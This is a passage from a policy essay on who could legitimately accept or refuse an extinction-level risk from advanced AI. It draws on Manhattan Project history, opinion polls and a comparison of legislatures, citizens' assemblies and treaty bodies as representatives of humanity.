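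The Manhattan Project shows how easily people can misjudge a rival. Fear of a German bomb persuaded Compton and Oppenheimer to continue, although Compton reportedly thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Bethe later worked on the hydrogen bomb because he assumed German scientists had thought of it too. According to Inside Science, Germany had mostly abandoned its effort by 1942. AI developers can see their competitors' products, so they know the race is real, but they may still be wrong about whether a rival would agree to stop.

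The same problem is also an argument against letting each country decide alone, because the most optimistic government would in effect decide for all the others. If ten countries could build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 65 percent.

### A user representative for humanity

In the military, a useful representative speaks for the people exposed, sees the evidence, has enough rank to disagree with the official accepting the risk, and can refuse the risk before the exposure begins. No existing institution meets all four conditions as a representative of humanity.

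| Candidate | Whom it speaks for | Can it see secret evidence? | Can it stop a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National legislature | One country's citizens | Yes, in closed session | Yes, within its own country |
| Citizens' assembly | A cross-section of the public | Only if ordinary members get access | Only if a law gives it that power |
| Treaty body | Its member governments | Only what members share | Only if members enforce its decisions |

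**Elected bodies** can refuse the risk, but they do not always act on public concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Congress has not yet passed any of the major proposals to regulate the most advanced systems.

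These polls make it hard for a company or a government to claim that the public has silently consented to the risk. They don't show that the public refuses it, because a person can be worried about AI and still want its benefits, or want America to build it before China does.

American opinion can't represent the world's either. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If Americans refused the risk, they might deny other countries something they want, but accepting it would expose those countries to a danger they did not choose. Being excited about AI in general also doesn't mean consenting to a chance of extinction.

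**Citizens' assemblies** could ask members of the public how large a risk of extinction they would accept, if any, and for what benefits. Organizers choose members by lot, give them time to question experts from several sides, and ask for a recommendation. A global assembly could draw its members in proportion to each region's population. It would have no authority to enforce its objections, but a legislature could fix this by promising not to approve a system without the assembly's agreement.

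**Treaty bodies** would include some governments that do not answer to their own people, and enforcement would depend on the countries with the strongest reasons to cheat. But an agreement to refuse the risk is easier to justify than an agreement to accept it, because an effective refusal would need only the few countries able to build such a system. Nearly 200 countries would be exposed to the danger, and all of them could claim a say in whether to accept it. Even if 99 percent of the world's people agreed to accept it, 80 million would not.

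The military's rule on concurrence has a similar imbalance, since users can object to a risk but cannot accept it on their own. A representative for humanity who could only refuse a risk would need less authority than one who could approve it. A wrong refusal would deprive people of some of the benefits of AI until the representative reconsidered, which would be too late for some of them, but nobody could reconsider a wrong approval.

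People who have not been born can't concur with accepting a risk, but regulators already protect some of them. Kent cites British guidelines on buried nuclear waste, which gave people living at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive when the waste was buried. Extinction raises a further difficulty because the future people would never exist. Kent counts their absence as a loss both to them and to the present generation, but concedes that both views are hard to defend and that nobody knows whether most people share them.
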